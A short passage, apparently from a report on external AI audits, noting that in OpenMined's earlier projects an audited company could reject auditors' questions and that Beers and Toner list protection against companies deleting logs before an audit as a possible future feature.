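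In OpenMined's projects up to then, the audited company could also reject any question, which would let a dishonest operator block questions that might expose misreporting. Beers and Toner list, as a possible future feature, protection against a company deleting its logs before an audit.
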